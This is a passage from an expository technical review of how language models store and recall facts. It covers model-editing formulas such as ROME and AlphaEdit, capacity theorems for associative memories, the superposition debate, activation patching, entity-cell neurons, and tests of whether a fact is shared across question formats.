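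They also report that ROME makes a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Random overlaps cannot explain this, because in 4,096 dimensions, 100 independent edits would disturb an old fact by only about 0.16 times the effect of one edit. The damage must come from something missing from the random case, such as the heavy tails, edits that push in the same direction, or changes that grow larger as the model deteriorates.

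### Protecting chosen facts with a null space

An editor can also forbid any change to a chosen set of facts. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, does this by null-space projection. The editor collects the keys of the facts to protect and finds the directions orthogonal to all of them, which together form the null space. A matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and deletes the rest, so $P k = 0$ for every protected key. In its simplest form, the update for one fact is

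$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_e - W k_e)\,(P k_e)^{\top}}{k_e^{\top} P k_e}$$

This is the ROME formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. ROME keeps the total error on the old facts small, while the projection leaves the output for each protected fact exactly unchanged, however many edits are made.

In the small network of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, the projection allows an edit to "Fish have eggs" because the two input units that only this proposition uses lie in the null space. But the code for "Dogs have fur" is a combination of three others, so protecting those three makes $P k_e = 0$. The formula then divides by zero, and no edit of this kind exists.

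A trained language model is closer to the second case. Its facts far outnumber the dimensions of a layer, and keys from enough ordinary text span the whole space, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. The editor must instead use directions in which the protected keys have small components, which makes the protection approximate.

The repair can also increase the edit's effect on facts outside the protected set. Suppose only a tenth of the length of $k_e$ lies in the permitted directions. The update must then be ten times as strong along that part to produce the full change. An unprotected key with a component of 0.05 along the same direction would receive half the change. The projection also preserves outdated answers as well as correct ones. If the protected set includes a question about Decker's current job, the model's answer to it will stay the same after the edit that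 installs McPhail.

### How many facts fit

A model can still give the right answer when the interference is larger than the answer. A language model chooses its next token by picking the candidate whose vector has the highest dot product with the output vector. In the example of 10,000 edits, the accumulated interference was 1.6 times as long as one edit. But if the edits changed outputs in unrelated directions, this interference spreads over all 4,096 dimensions, and its component along any particular candidate is only about $1.6/64 \approx 0.024$ times the length of one edit.

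The same reasoning gives the capacity of the whole memory. If it stores $N$ facts in $d$ dimensions, with random keys and values of length one, the right answer scores about 1 and a wrong answer scores about $\sqrt{N}/d$, positive or negative. For 100,000 facts in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.077. Across the ten billion pairings of a subject with a candidate answer, the highest wrong score should be about 0.5, still below the lowest right score. The memory can therefore return every fact correctly while storing 24 times as many facts as it has dimensions.

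Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights, $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that keys and values are random directions and that every subject has a different answer. With orthogonal keys, the limit is $d$. Allowing overlap therefore greatly increases capacity, and the final choice among candidates removes the small errors that overlap introduces.

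The result for the single matrix depends on the assumption that answers differ. Suppose 10,000 of the stored people are American. When the matrix is queried about anyone else, each of those facts adds a small random amount to the score for "American". Because these amounts all fall on one candidate answer, their typical total is the full 1.6, which is larger than the right answer's score. The matrix would wrongly return "American" for roughly a quarter of people from small countries. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall as low as $d$ in such cases.

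An MLP layer with $m$ neurons can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, again apart from logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues trained memories of both kinds on a simple task and found that the maximum number of associations each could hold at 99% accuracy scaled as predicted. They also proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can answer every question about an artificial world of $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, even when irrelevant tokens surround the subject and the relation. This works if either the attention weights or the MLP weights are numerous enough to store the $S \times R$ facts, so in theory the facts don't have to be in the MLP layers.

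A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the sum of grids that defines $W$, so training can lead to overlapping storage without elaborate design or special pressure.

Storing facts in dedicated neurons takes far more weights than overlapping storage. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses dedicated neurons because they simplify its proofs. Its design has orthogonal vectors for all subjects, relations and answers, and reserves three neurons for each possible pair of a subject and an answer. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs three million neurons, even if there are only ten relations and so only 10,000 facts. Overlapping storage needs a number of weights roughly proportional to those 10,000 facts.

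The number of facts also sets a minimum amount of storage for any design. A list that gives each of $F$ subjects one of $F$ possible answers can take $F^F$ forms, so telling them apart takes $F \log_2 F$ bits, or about 20 million bits for a million subjects. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe that reaches this rate. Their MLP multiplies the input by two random matrices $A$ and $G$, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix $B$:

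$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

Only $B$ depends on the facts, and it is a sum of grids like the matrix $W$ above. Multiplying the two random views of the input makes the memory respond approximately to the square of the overlap between keys. An overlap of 0.6 then counts as 0.36, and one of 1/64 as 1/4,096, though the random matrices add noise of their own. For random keys and values, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor, called the margin, is at least

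$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

for some constant $c$. The 1 is the signal, and the term after it is the crosstalk. To store a given number of facts, the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version of the new one.

Inside a transformer, a margin barely above zero is not enough, because attention mixes other tokens into the key before it reaches the MLP. When Garcia and colleagues placed MLPs of increasing width in a small transformer, the MLPs stored every fact at widths well below those the transformer needed to use the facts reliably. The keys and values of real models also form clusters rather than being random, and the general version of the bound includes penalties for crowded keys, crowded values and the alignment between the two. The theory therefore predicts the most interference between subjects that the model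 represents similarly.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is equivalent to a memory of this kind, which stores a list of examples, once one corrects for correlations among its neurons. This doesn't confirm the atomic-fact assumption, because the proof works for any set of inputs varied enough to span the neurons' activity, including meaningless ones. The same weights therefore correspond to infinitely many lists, and the theorem doesn't identify any one of them as the facts the model learned.

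One editing experiment avoided interference altogether by replacing the entire MLP of a small transformer with a new one built from the corrected list of facts. The transformer then recalled nearly all the facts correctly, both edited and unedited. Existing editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts. The replacement worked only because the experimenters had the complete list of facts, which nobody has for a model trained on ordinary text.

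### Superposition in the residual stream and in neurons

The theorems count facts, which are associations between vectors, whereas superposition originally described the features that a network represents at a given moment. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce superposition in small networks, with features in directions that are not quite orthogonal. Superposition works best when few features are active at once, since inactive ones cause no interference.

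*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, and a dot product has to recover each of them, then a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and not many fewer will do. For a fixed $k$, doubling the dimensions squares the number of features. The factor $k^2$ allows for the worst case, in which all the active features interfere in the same direction, as happens when editing errors grow linearly. More complicated decoders can recover the features with about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions.

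*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 paper, reports that open language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and that these features overlap. Researchers disagree about whether MLP neurons also do this. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer working near full capacity compresses features this way in its residual stream but not in its neurons.

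The first of Linsefors's four reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to work well. Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq had already studied this in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, using a network they designed to run many small circuits on shared neurons. Signals from active circuits leaked into inactive ones and returned as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors appeared only from the second layer on. This limits what the capacity theorems show about deep models, because those theorems concern a single memory or a single transformer block.

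The second reason is that compression is more necessary in the residual stream, which is usually several times narrower than the MLP's list of neurons and has to carry the output of every earlier layer. Third, a network could clean up the noise by correcting errors as it goes, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. The last reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. We would expect more if the layers were computing in superposition, although the count depends on where the method draws the boundaries between parts.

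The argument about error correction is the most open to challenge. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed the residual streams of language models and found that small disturbances had little effect. They report signs that the correction favors the directions of features over arbitrary directions, as the theory of computing in superposition predicts. If so, models do use some of their resources for error correction, though this doesn't show that their neurons compute in superposition.

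Toy models give mixed evidence on whether trained networks compute in superposition. One small network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, by contrast, a network trained to recognize valid pairs of first and last names relied partly on the same superposition mechanism as a network built by hand.

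Models know more facts than they have neurons, which is an obvious objection to Linsefors, who considers how this could be possible without superposition. One possible answer, based on the associative memories, is that a fact doesn't need its own neuron. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 67 million weights in its second matrix, and capacity grows with the number of weights. One neuron can stand for home-improvement retailers and take part in every fact about them, while the combination of active neurons distinguishes Home Depot from Lowe's. Evidence from real neurons supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that facts depend on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

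Clean neurons would not remove every kind of interference, because they are still connected through the narrower residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the resulting unintended connections, which are useless or harmful to the model. Many may do little harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, many of the connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together.

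### Readable neurons and separable facts

The dispute over neurons matters less for editing than it might seem, because interference depends on how much keys overlap, not on whether each neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose every neuron stands for exactly one concept, and Home Depot and Lowe's each activate ten neurons equally strongly. If they share six of these, such as the neurons for hardware, retail and American companies, the dot product of their keys is 0.6. Without a covariance correction, 60% of an edit to one reaches the other, even though a researcher could interpret every neuron involved.

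The reverse is also possible. Take four subjects with the keys

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Every neuron is active for every subject, so no single neuron identifies a subject. An edit to one fact can change every weight in the matrix, but the other three answers stay exactly the same because the keys are orthogonal. With many more facts than dimensions, the keys can only be nearly orthogonal, so an edit shifts the other answers slightly, usually too little to change which candidate scores highest. Facts can therefore share every weight and still be changed almost independently, as long as their keys overlap little and the errors from successive edits don't add up in the same direction.

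## Tracing how trained models recall a fact

Each associative memory described so far is a single matrix, and its builders know what it contains. A trained language model has dozens of layers, and nobody knows in advance which of them make it continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To find out, researchers interfere with the model while it runs and check whether the answer changes. Recording which neurons are active isn't enough, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

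### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether a model's answer depends on one part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher replaces that part's output with zero or with its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the model is asked for the capital of France and no longer answers "Paris", the answer depended on that part, at least for this prompt. But if a neuron's output is normally close to 5, the later layers have rarely or never received a zero from it, so the answer may fail because the input is strange rather than because information about France is missing. Replacing the output with its average removes only what was particular to the prompt.

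Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run of the same model. Suppose a model answers "German" to "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "English" to the same prompt about Bill Gates. The researcher saves the vectors from the Merkel run, then runs the Gates prompt and swaps in the saved vector at one layer and one token position. The later layers use the swapped vector in their computation. If the model now answers "German", that vector was enough to determine the answer. Putting a Gates vector into the Merkel run shows whether the answer "German" needed the information at that point.

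If ablating a part of the model leaves the answer unchanged, that part may still have produced the original answer, since another part can take over, as with Clouseau's two beliefs.

### From a name to an answer

Experiments of this kind led to a standard account of recall in three stages. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes this account and then tests one of the stages. The first stage gathers the subject's tokens. A name usually takes up several tokens, none of which identifies the person alone, so attention in the early layers brings information from "Angela" to the last token of "Merkel". In the second stage, enrichment, the early MLP layers add Merkel's attributes to the vector at that position. The third stage is extraction. Information about the relation ("mother tongue") moves to the end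 of the prompt, and attention there takes the matching attribute from the enriched vector.

The enriched vector has to hold more than the attribute the user wants. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model processes the name without any information about the relation. Its vector for "Merkel" would be the same if the prompt continued with her party or birthplace instead, so whatever the MLP layers add there has to serve all of these questions. Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier results consistent with this. For many relations, an approximately linear function of the enriched vector is enough to produce the attribute. Researchers have also estimated how much a model knows about an entity from this vector alone, without having the model answer any questions.

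Recall doesn't always follow these stages exactly. When the relation comes after the subject's name, deeper attention and MLP layers can also add the fact at the relation's tokens or at the end of the prompt, where the model has information about both the subject and the relation. The keys for facts added there could differ by relation, unlike the keys that ROME takes from the subject's name.

The account gives the order of events and their rough location, but it doesn't explain how an MLP layer turns a name into an attribute. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for a simple case, in which early MLP layers map an athlete's name to a sport. Despite considerable effort, they could not explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Recall of even these simple facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, and the work became a standard argument against studying single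 neurons.

### Which layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues looked more closely at enrichment. For each prompt, they searched for a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer, but not if any layer is removed. They ran the search on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using facts from a range of domains.

They first found where enrichment ends. They copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers at the same position, so that no later layer could alter it. Enrichment ends at the earliest layer for which this leaves the answer unchanged, which is layer 9 in their worked example, Merkel's mother tongue.

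They then tried to skip layers before that point, using a second prompt about Gates, whose name has the same number of tokens. They put Merkel's starting vector straight into a later layer and filled the skipped layers with vectors from the Gates run, so those layers could pass only Gates's information to later tokens. If the model still answered "German", it could do so without processing Merkel in those layers. Jumping to layer 4 still produced "German", but jumping to layer 5 produced "English". The search always takes the longest jump that works and then starts again from the layer it reached, so the next jump went from layer 4 to layer 8.

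For most facts, the set ended in the early or middle layers, as the three-stage account predicts. It usually contained more than one layer, often with gaps between them, so no single layer turned the name into the attribute. Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the normal end point. For most facts, they found at least one other set of layers that produced the answer. These alternatives were longer and extended deeper into the model.

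They conclude that the model stores each fact across the parameters of several layers, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. As they explain, a layer may be necessary because it retrieves the attribute from its parameters, because it prepares the vector so that another layer can retrieve the attribute, or because it converts the result into a form that later layers can use. Only the first of these involves storing the fact, so the model could need three layers to recall a fact stored entirely in one. Two facts that need the same layer might also be stored in different parameters, since one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million of them.

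The alternative sets matter more for someone who wants to remove a fact. Earlier work found redundancy at the extraction stage, including attention heads that do little until the heads they duplicate stop working. If enrichment has backups as well, disabling the layers a model normally uses for a fact may not make the fact inaccessible. However, Hochman and colleagues found these routes by giving layers inputs they never receive in normal operation, such as a subject's starting vector delivered straight to a middle layer, so the model may never use the routes on its own. They also suggest that the need for several steps could explain why edits often work best away from the layers where tracing locates a fact.

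### Neurons for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for a unit much smaller than a layer, a single neuron that gives a model access to what it knows about a person or place. They call such a neuron an entity cell. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They chose 200 popular entities, such as countries, cities and famous people, and wrote several prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded every neuron's activity and expressed it as $z$, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

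$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores well if it responds strongly to every prompt about the entity. A neuron whose responses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, but with a standard deviation of 5 it would score 20. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers and about 530,000 neurons, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers.

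A neuron can respond to a name every time without doing anything useful, so the team ran two tests. In the first, they multiplied each candidate neuron's activity by a negative number and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the matching entity. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activity by −3 reduced the recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump was 0.996. Across all entities, 131 of the 200 candidates passed, meaning that the model recalled much less about the matching entity but otherwise continued to work.

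This is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off. A factor of zero would remove the neuron's contribution, whereas a factor of −3 replaces it with a push three times as strong in the opposite direction. The test shows that the neuron specifically influences recall about Obama, but not that the model would forget Obama if the neuron were silent.

The second test activated a cell when the prompt contained no name. The team replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector for an entity, and then set one cell to the activity it has when the name is present. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. There were 262 questions for the 131 cells that had passed the first test, and the model could answer 109 of them by this standard when it saw the real name.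 Activating the right cell restored 63.3% of these answers. The average vector alone restored 1.8%, and so did activating another entity's cell.

The large gap over the controls is strong evidence that many of these neurons encode the identity of a particular entity. The 63.3% may be somewhat too high, since the team tuned the activation strength separately for each entity. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities about which the model could answer at least one question, and adding more neurons helped with only one more entity.

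The neurons also respond to different ways of writing a name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same top neuron, and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for the acronym FBI and for Paris in several languages. The neurons also stayed in place after the additional training that turns Qwen2.5-7B into a chat model.

The evidence for this in other models is weaker. Candidate cells appeared in the early layers of all seven models the team studied, but interventions had weaker and less consistent effects in the other six. Those six included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, from the same model families in which Hochman and colleagues found recall spread over several layers. The two results are compatible, because activating an entity cell in an early layer leaves all the later layers running, and they may carry out the remaining steps from "Obama" to the name of a spouse.

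These experiments isolate entities rather than individual facts. Suppressing the Obama cell disrupts the model's access to his spouse, birthplace and profession all at once. That could be useful to someone who wants a model to lose everything it knows about one person. But a Home Depot cell would be equally involved in questions about the company's chief executive and its headquarters, so the owner who wants to change only the chief executive would have to alter what later layers do with the cell's output.

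### How many neurons it takes to break a fact

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published the first part of a study by Shone and Dunlap that tries again to explain facts in terms of neurons. Earlier work mostly collected the texts that activate a neuron, and these texts often seem unrelated to each other. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what the neuron contributes once it is active.

The contribution has a simple form. Each neuron $j$ has one fixed vector $w_j$, a column of the MLP layer's second matrix, and the layer adds to the residual stream

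$$\sum_j a_j w_j$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activity. The context determines how strongly the neuron pushes and in which of two opposite directions, but the line along which it pushes never changes. If researchers can interpret $w_j$, they know what the neuron can contribute in any context.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced it in July. The J stands for Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many token positions gives one matrix per layer, which translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely. The translation is imperfect. Ayonrinde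 and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they built a version that mostly discards those positions.

Interpreting a neuron by its inputs can give a different picture from interpreting it by its output, as one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows. It activates for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases its output makes "John" more likely.

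Shone and Dunlap report that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they moved outputs to other layers, most still raised the probability of words for the original concept.

The third finding, mentioned earlier, is that a fact depends on many neurons, most of them for related concepts. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 15 of the 18 test facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. As the researchers removed more of the relevant neurons, the probability of the first token of the correct answer fell step by step, and no single neuron's removal erased the fact.

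These are small numbers compared with the size of such a model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 273 of them would be 0.06%. Whether changing so few neurons would leave other facts intact depends on what else they do, and a neuron with one clear meaning can still be involved in many facts. For example, 新智元 points out that anyone who tried to delete knowledge of hacking through the "John" neuron would also affect an answer about the Bible, although the two facts have only a name in common.

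When the researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges was also a celebrated Latin American writer, so the model seems to have kept some of the information that pointed to García Márquez but lost the part that distinguished him from others. If the model stored the authorship as one indivisible record, deleting it would be more likely to produce an unrelated answer or none. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of the false statements language models make may arise in the same way, when a piece of knowledge is missing and the remaining information points to a plausible substitute.

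This also suggests why a model can depend on a single neuron in one experiment and on a hundred in another. An entity cell acts early and influences everything that follows, and Yona and colleagues pushed its activation strongly in the wrong direction. Many neurons can support an answer such as "García Márquez", including those for the novel, the country and the literary movement, so removing any one of them leaves the others. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as reaching the output through several paths, which fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found between layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the same analysis to check whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it.

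### The dispute over readable neurons

The study is part of a wider argument about whether neurons are meaningful units. In 2023 most interpretability researchers thought they were not. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. One neuron in the Anthropic model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. The Anthropic study used this method to break down the activity of one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

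Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned the need for this step. They traced circuits, the chains of components that lead from a prompt to an answer, using neurons alone. These circuits needed about as few units as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

The strongest claims for neurons come from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Most of the apparent mixtures are neurons that extended their job to neighboring things during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later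 detected "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

The 90% figure depends on judgment, as Cammarata says. It changes with what counts as one job and how much weight a researcher gives to weak activity. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If a researcher ignores the weak responses, it counts as a neuron for one ship rather than for a broader subject. Researchers who edit models can't simply ignore them, because these responses are one reason the keys of related subjects overlap.

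Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its MLP layers into experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activity to zero at every step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for "tornado". Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

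*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon replied that the sparsity figures came from one model. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

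A router decides which tokens each expert processes, so an expert's neurons may look specialized because the router has already sorted the text. To check this, inneratom-ai also sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two models of this type, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, but did recount that model's neurons. The recount included a shared expert that is always active and that the original test had left alone. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule rather than 7.8%, and a better ranking lowered the required share to 12%.

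Both sides' numbers can be correct, since the share of neurons and the number of neurons measure different things. A researcher who wants to read everything that contributes to a prediction has to deal with the number, and 286,000 neurons per token is a lot to read even if each has a clear meaning. For interference between facts, the share is more informative. Suppose two keys each have $k$ of a layer's $m$ neurons active, chosen at random and with equal positive strength. On average they share $k^2/m$ neurons, and each shared neuron contributes $1/k$ to the dot product of the two unit-length keys, which therefore averages

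$$\frac{k^2}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{k} = \frac{k}{m}$$

Under these assumptions, the overlap would fall from 0.379 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.215 in the largest, even though the number of active neurons rises twentyfold. Real neurons' activations vary in strength, can be negative, and don't occur at random, so the actual overlaps will be different. But having more active neurons doesn't by itself imply that facts interfere more, and Hu and colleagues measured overlaps closer to zero in larger models.

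### Facts are connections between concepts

Neither side's figures measure recall of facts in particular. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with any obscure fact. Suppose the average loss is 2, and one token in a thousand depends on knowing a rare fact. If removing weak activity raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 10, the model has practically lost the facts, yet the average rises by only 0.009, or less than half a percent. A model could therefore forget a great deal and stay within the 2.9% limit. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, makes the related point that the results depend on the choice of prompts, while one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in situations nobody has tried.

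The claim that most neurons have one function is about concepts. Colorado is a concept, while "Denver is the capital of Colorado" is a fact, which the model has to represent through connections between the neurons for Colorado, capitals and Denver. Even if the Colorado neuron has a clear meaning, it is also involved in other facts about the state. Greater specialization could reduce the sharing of neurons between subjects. Cammarata found that a small image network uses one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. But even a language model with a separate neuron for every company would not have a separate neuron for each company's chief executive.

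Sparse circuits leave the same gap, because they show that an answer depends on relatively few neurons, but another answer may depend on many of the same ones. To find out whether two facts are separable, a researcher has to disturb one and measure the model's recall of the other. Yona and colleagues did this for whole entities when they suppressed the Obama cell and checked the model's recall of Trump. The equivalent test for a single fact would be harder to pass. After suppressing the model's recall of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, a researcher would have to check whether it still gives García Márquez as the author of *Love in the Time of Cholera* and Colombia as his country of birth.

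## Whether one stored fact answers every question about it

Researchers can test whether a fact is stored independently of the question by asking for the same fact in different ways. If a model stores the capital of France as a single item and can complete "The capital of France is", it should also be able to pick Paris from a list, as long as it can answer multiple-choice questions. Elhelo and colleagues tested this prediction by following individual facts through a model's training.

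### When facts appear during training

They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. They tested 230 facts from five relations, such as a company's headquarters and a musician's instrument, and asked about each fact in six formats at 105 checkpoints. Three formats require the model to produce the answer by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. The other three only require it to recognize an answer by choosing the right one of four, choosing the wrong one of two, or judging a statement true or false.

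The model counted as knowing a fact in a format once its probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over different wordings, passed 0.6. It counted as competent at a format once it knew a quarter of the facts that way. Write $E(f,t)$ for the first checkpoint at which the model knows fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ for the first at which it knows $f$ in any other format, and $E(t)$ for the first at which it is competent at format $t$. If every format draws on the same stored item, then

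$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(t)\big)$$

For example, a model that can already name Paris in answer to an open question should choose Paris from a list as soon as it becomes competent at multiple choice. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. For a version of the model with 32 billion parameters, the failure rate was 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 left the smaller model's failure rate near half, but the larger model's fell to 33.5% at 0.8.

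These failures are evidence against the idea that a fact's record is either present or absent. A single record that varies in strength could still produce them, because a model can be competent at a format and still fail on three-quarters of the facts. If one format requires a strongly stored fact and another works with a weakly stored one, the model will produce weakly stored facts in the first format late or never.

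The team's second test looked at how probabilities vary. They split the logarithm of the probability of a right answer into an average, a term for the fact, a term for the format, an interaction between the two, and noise from the wording:

$$\log p = \mu + \alpha_f + \beta_t + \gamma_{f,t} + \varepsilon$$

They argued that if the formats share a store, the interaction between fact and format, $\gamma_{f,t}$, should be zero, because a harder format should lower the scores for all facts equally. In the final model, this interaction explained 23% of the variance, up from 4% early in training. The fact alone explained 35%, the format 3% and the wording 39%.

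A shared store can also produce an interaction between fact and format. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer equal the strength of the stored fact minus the difficulty of the format. With strengths of 4 and 0 and difficulties of 0 and 2, the probability of a right answer is 98% in the easier format and 88% in the harder one for the strong fact, and 50% and 12% for the weak fact. The harder format lowers the log-probability by 0.11 for the strong fact and by 1.43 for the weak one, even though a single number describes each fact completely. Better evidence for separate storage would be pairs of facts where one is easier in the first format and the other is easier in the second.

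Of the facts the model could already produce, 40% to 90% appeared on time in other formats, leaving aside true-or-false judgments. Of the facts it could only recognize, 3% to 42% did. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. The wrong options were random answers from the same dataset, so one question about France's capital offered Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia. A model that connects France only with Europe can rule out Hanoi and Brasília. It may then pass the multiple-choice test with only part of the fact, which isn't enough to produce the name.

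### Separate parts for separate formats

The small sets of neurons and attention heads described in the first section come from the same team's search of four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For one fact in one format, they trained a mask, a list of on-off settings for all neurons and attention heads, to pick out a small set with three properties:

- The set is necessary if switching it off destroys the answer.
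- It is sufficient if it can bring the answer back. To test this, the team replaced "France" in the question with meaningless letters and restored only this set's original activity.
- It is specific if neither intervention affects other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, and changed the other average accuracies by at most 8%. Restoring a set's activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. These figures come from wordings the search had not used. At first, sets for different formats were not allowed to share neurons. Without this rule, two sets shared only about 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. Sets for similar formats sometimes shared more. In the largest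 model, the fill-in-the-blank set for official languages also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

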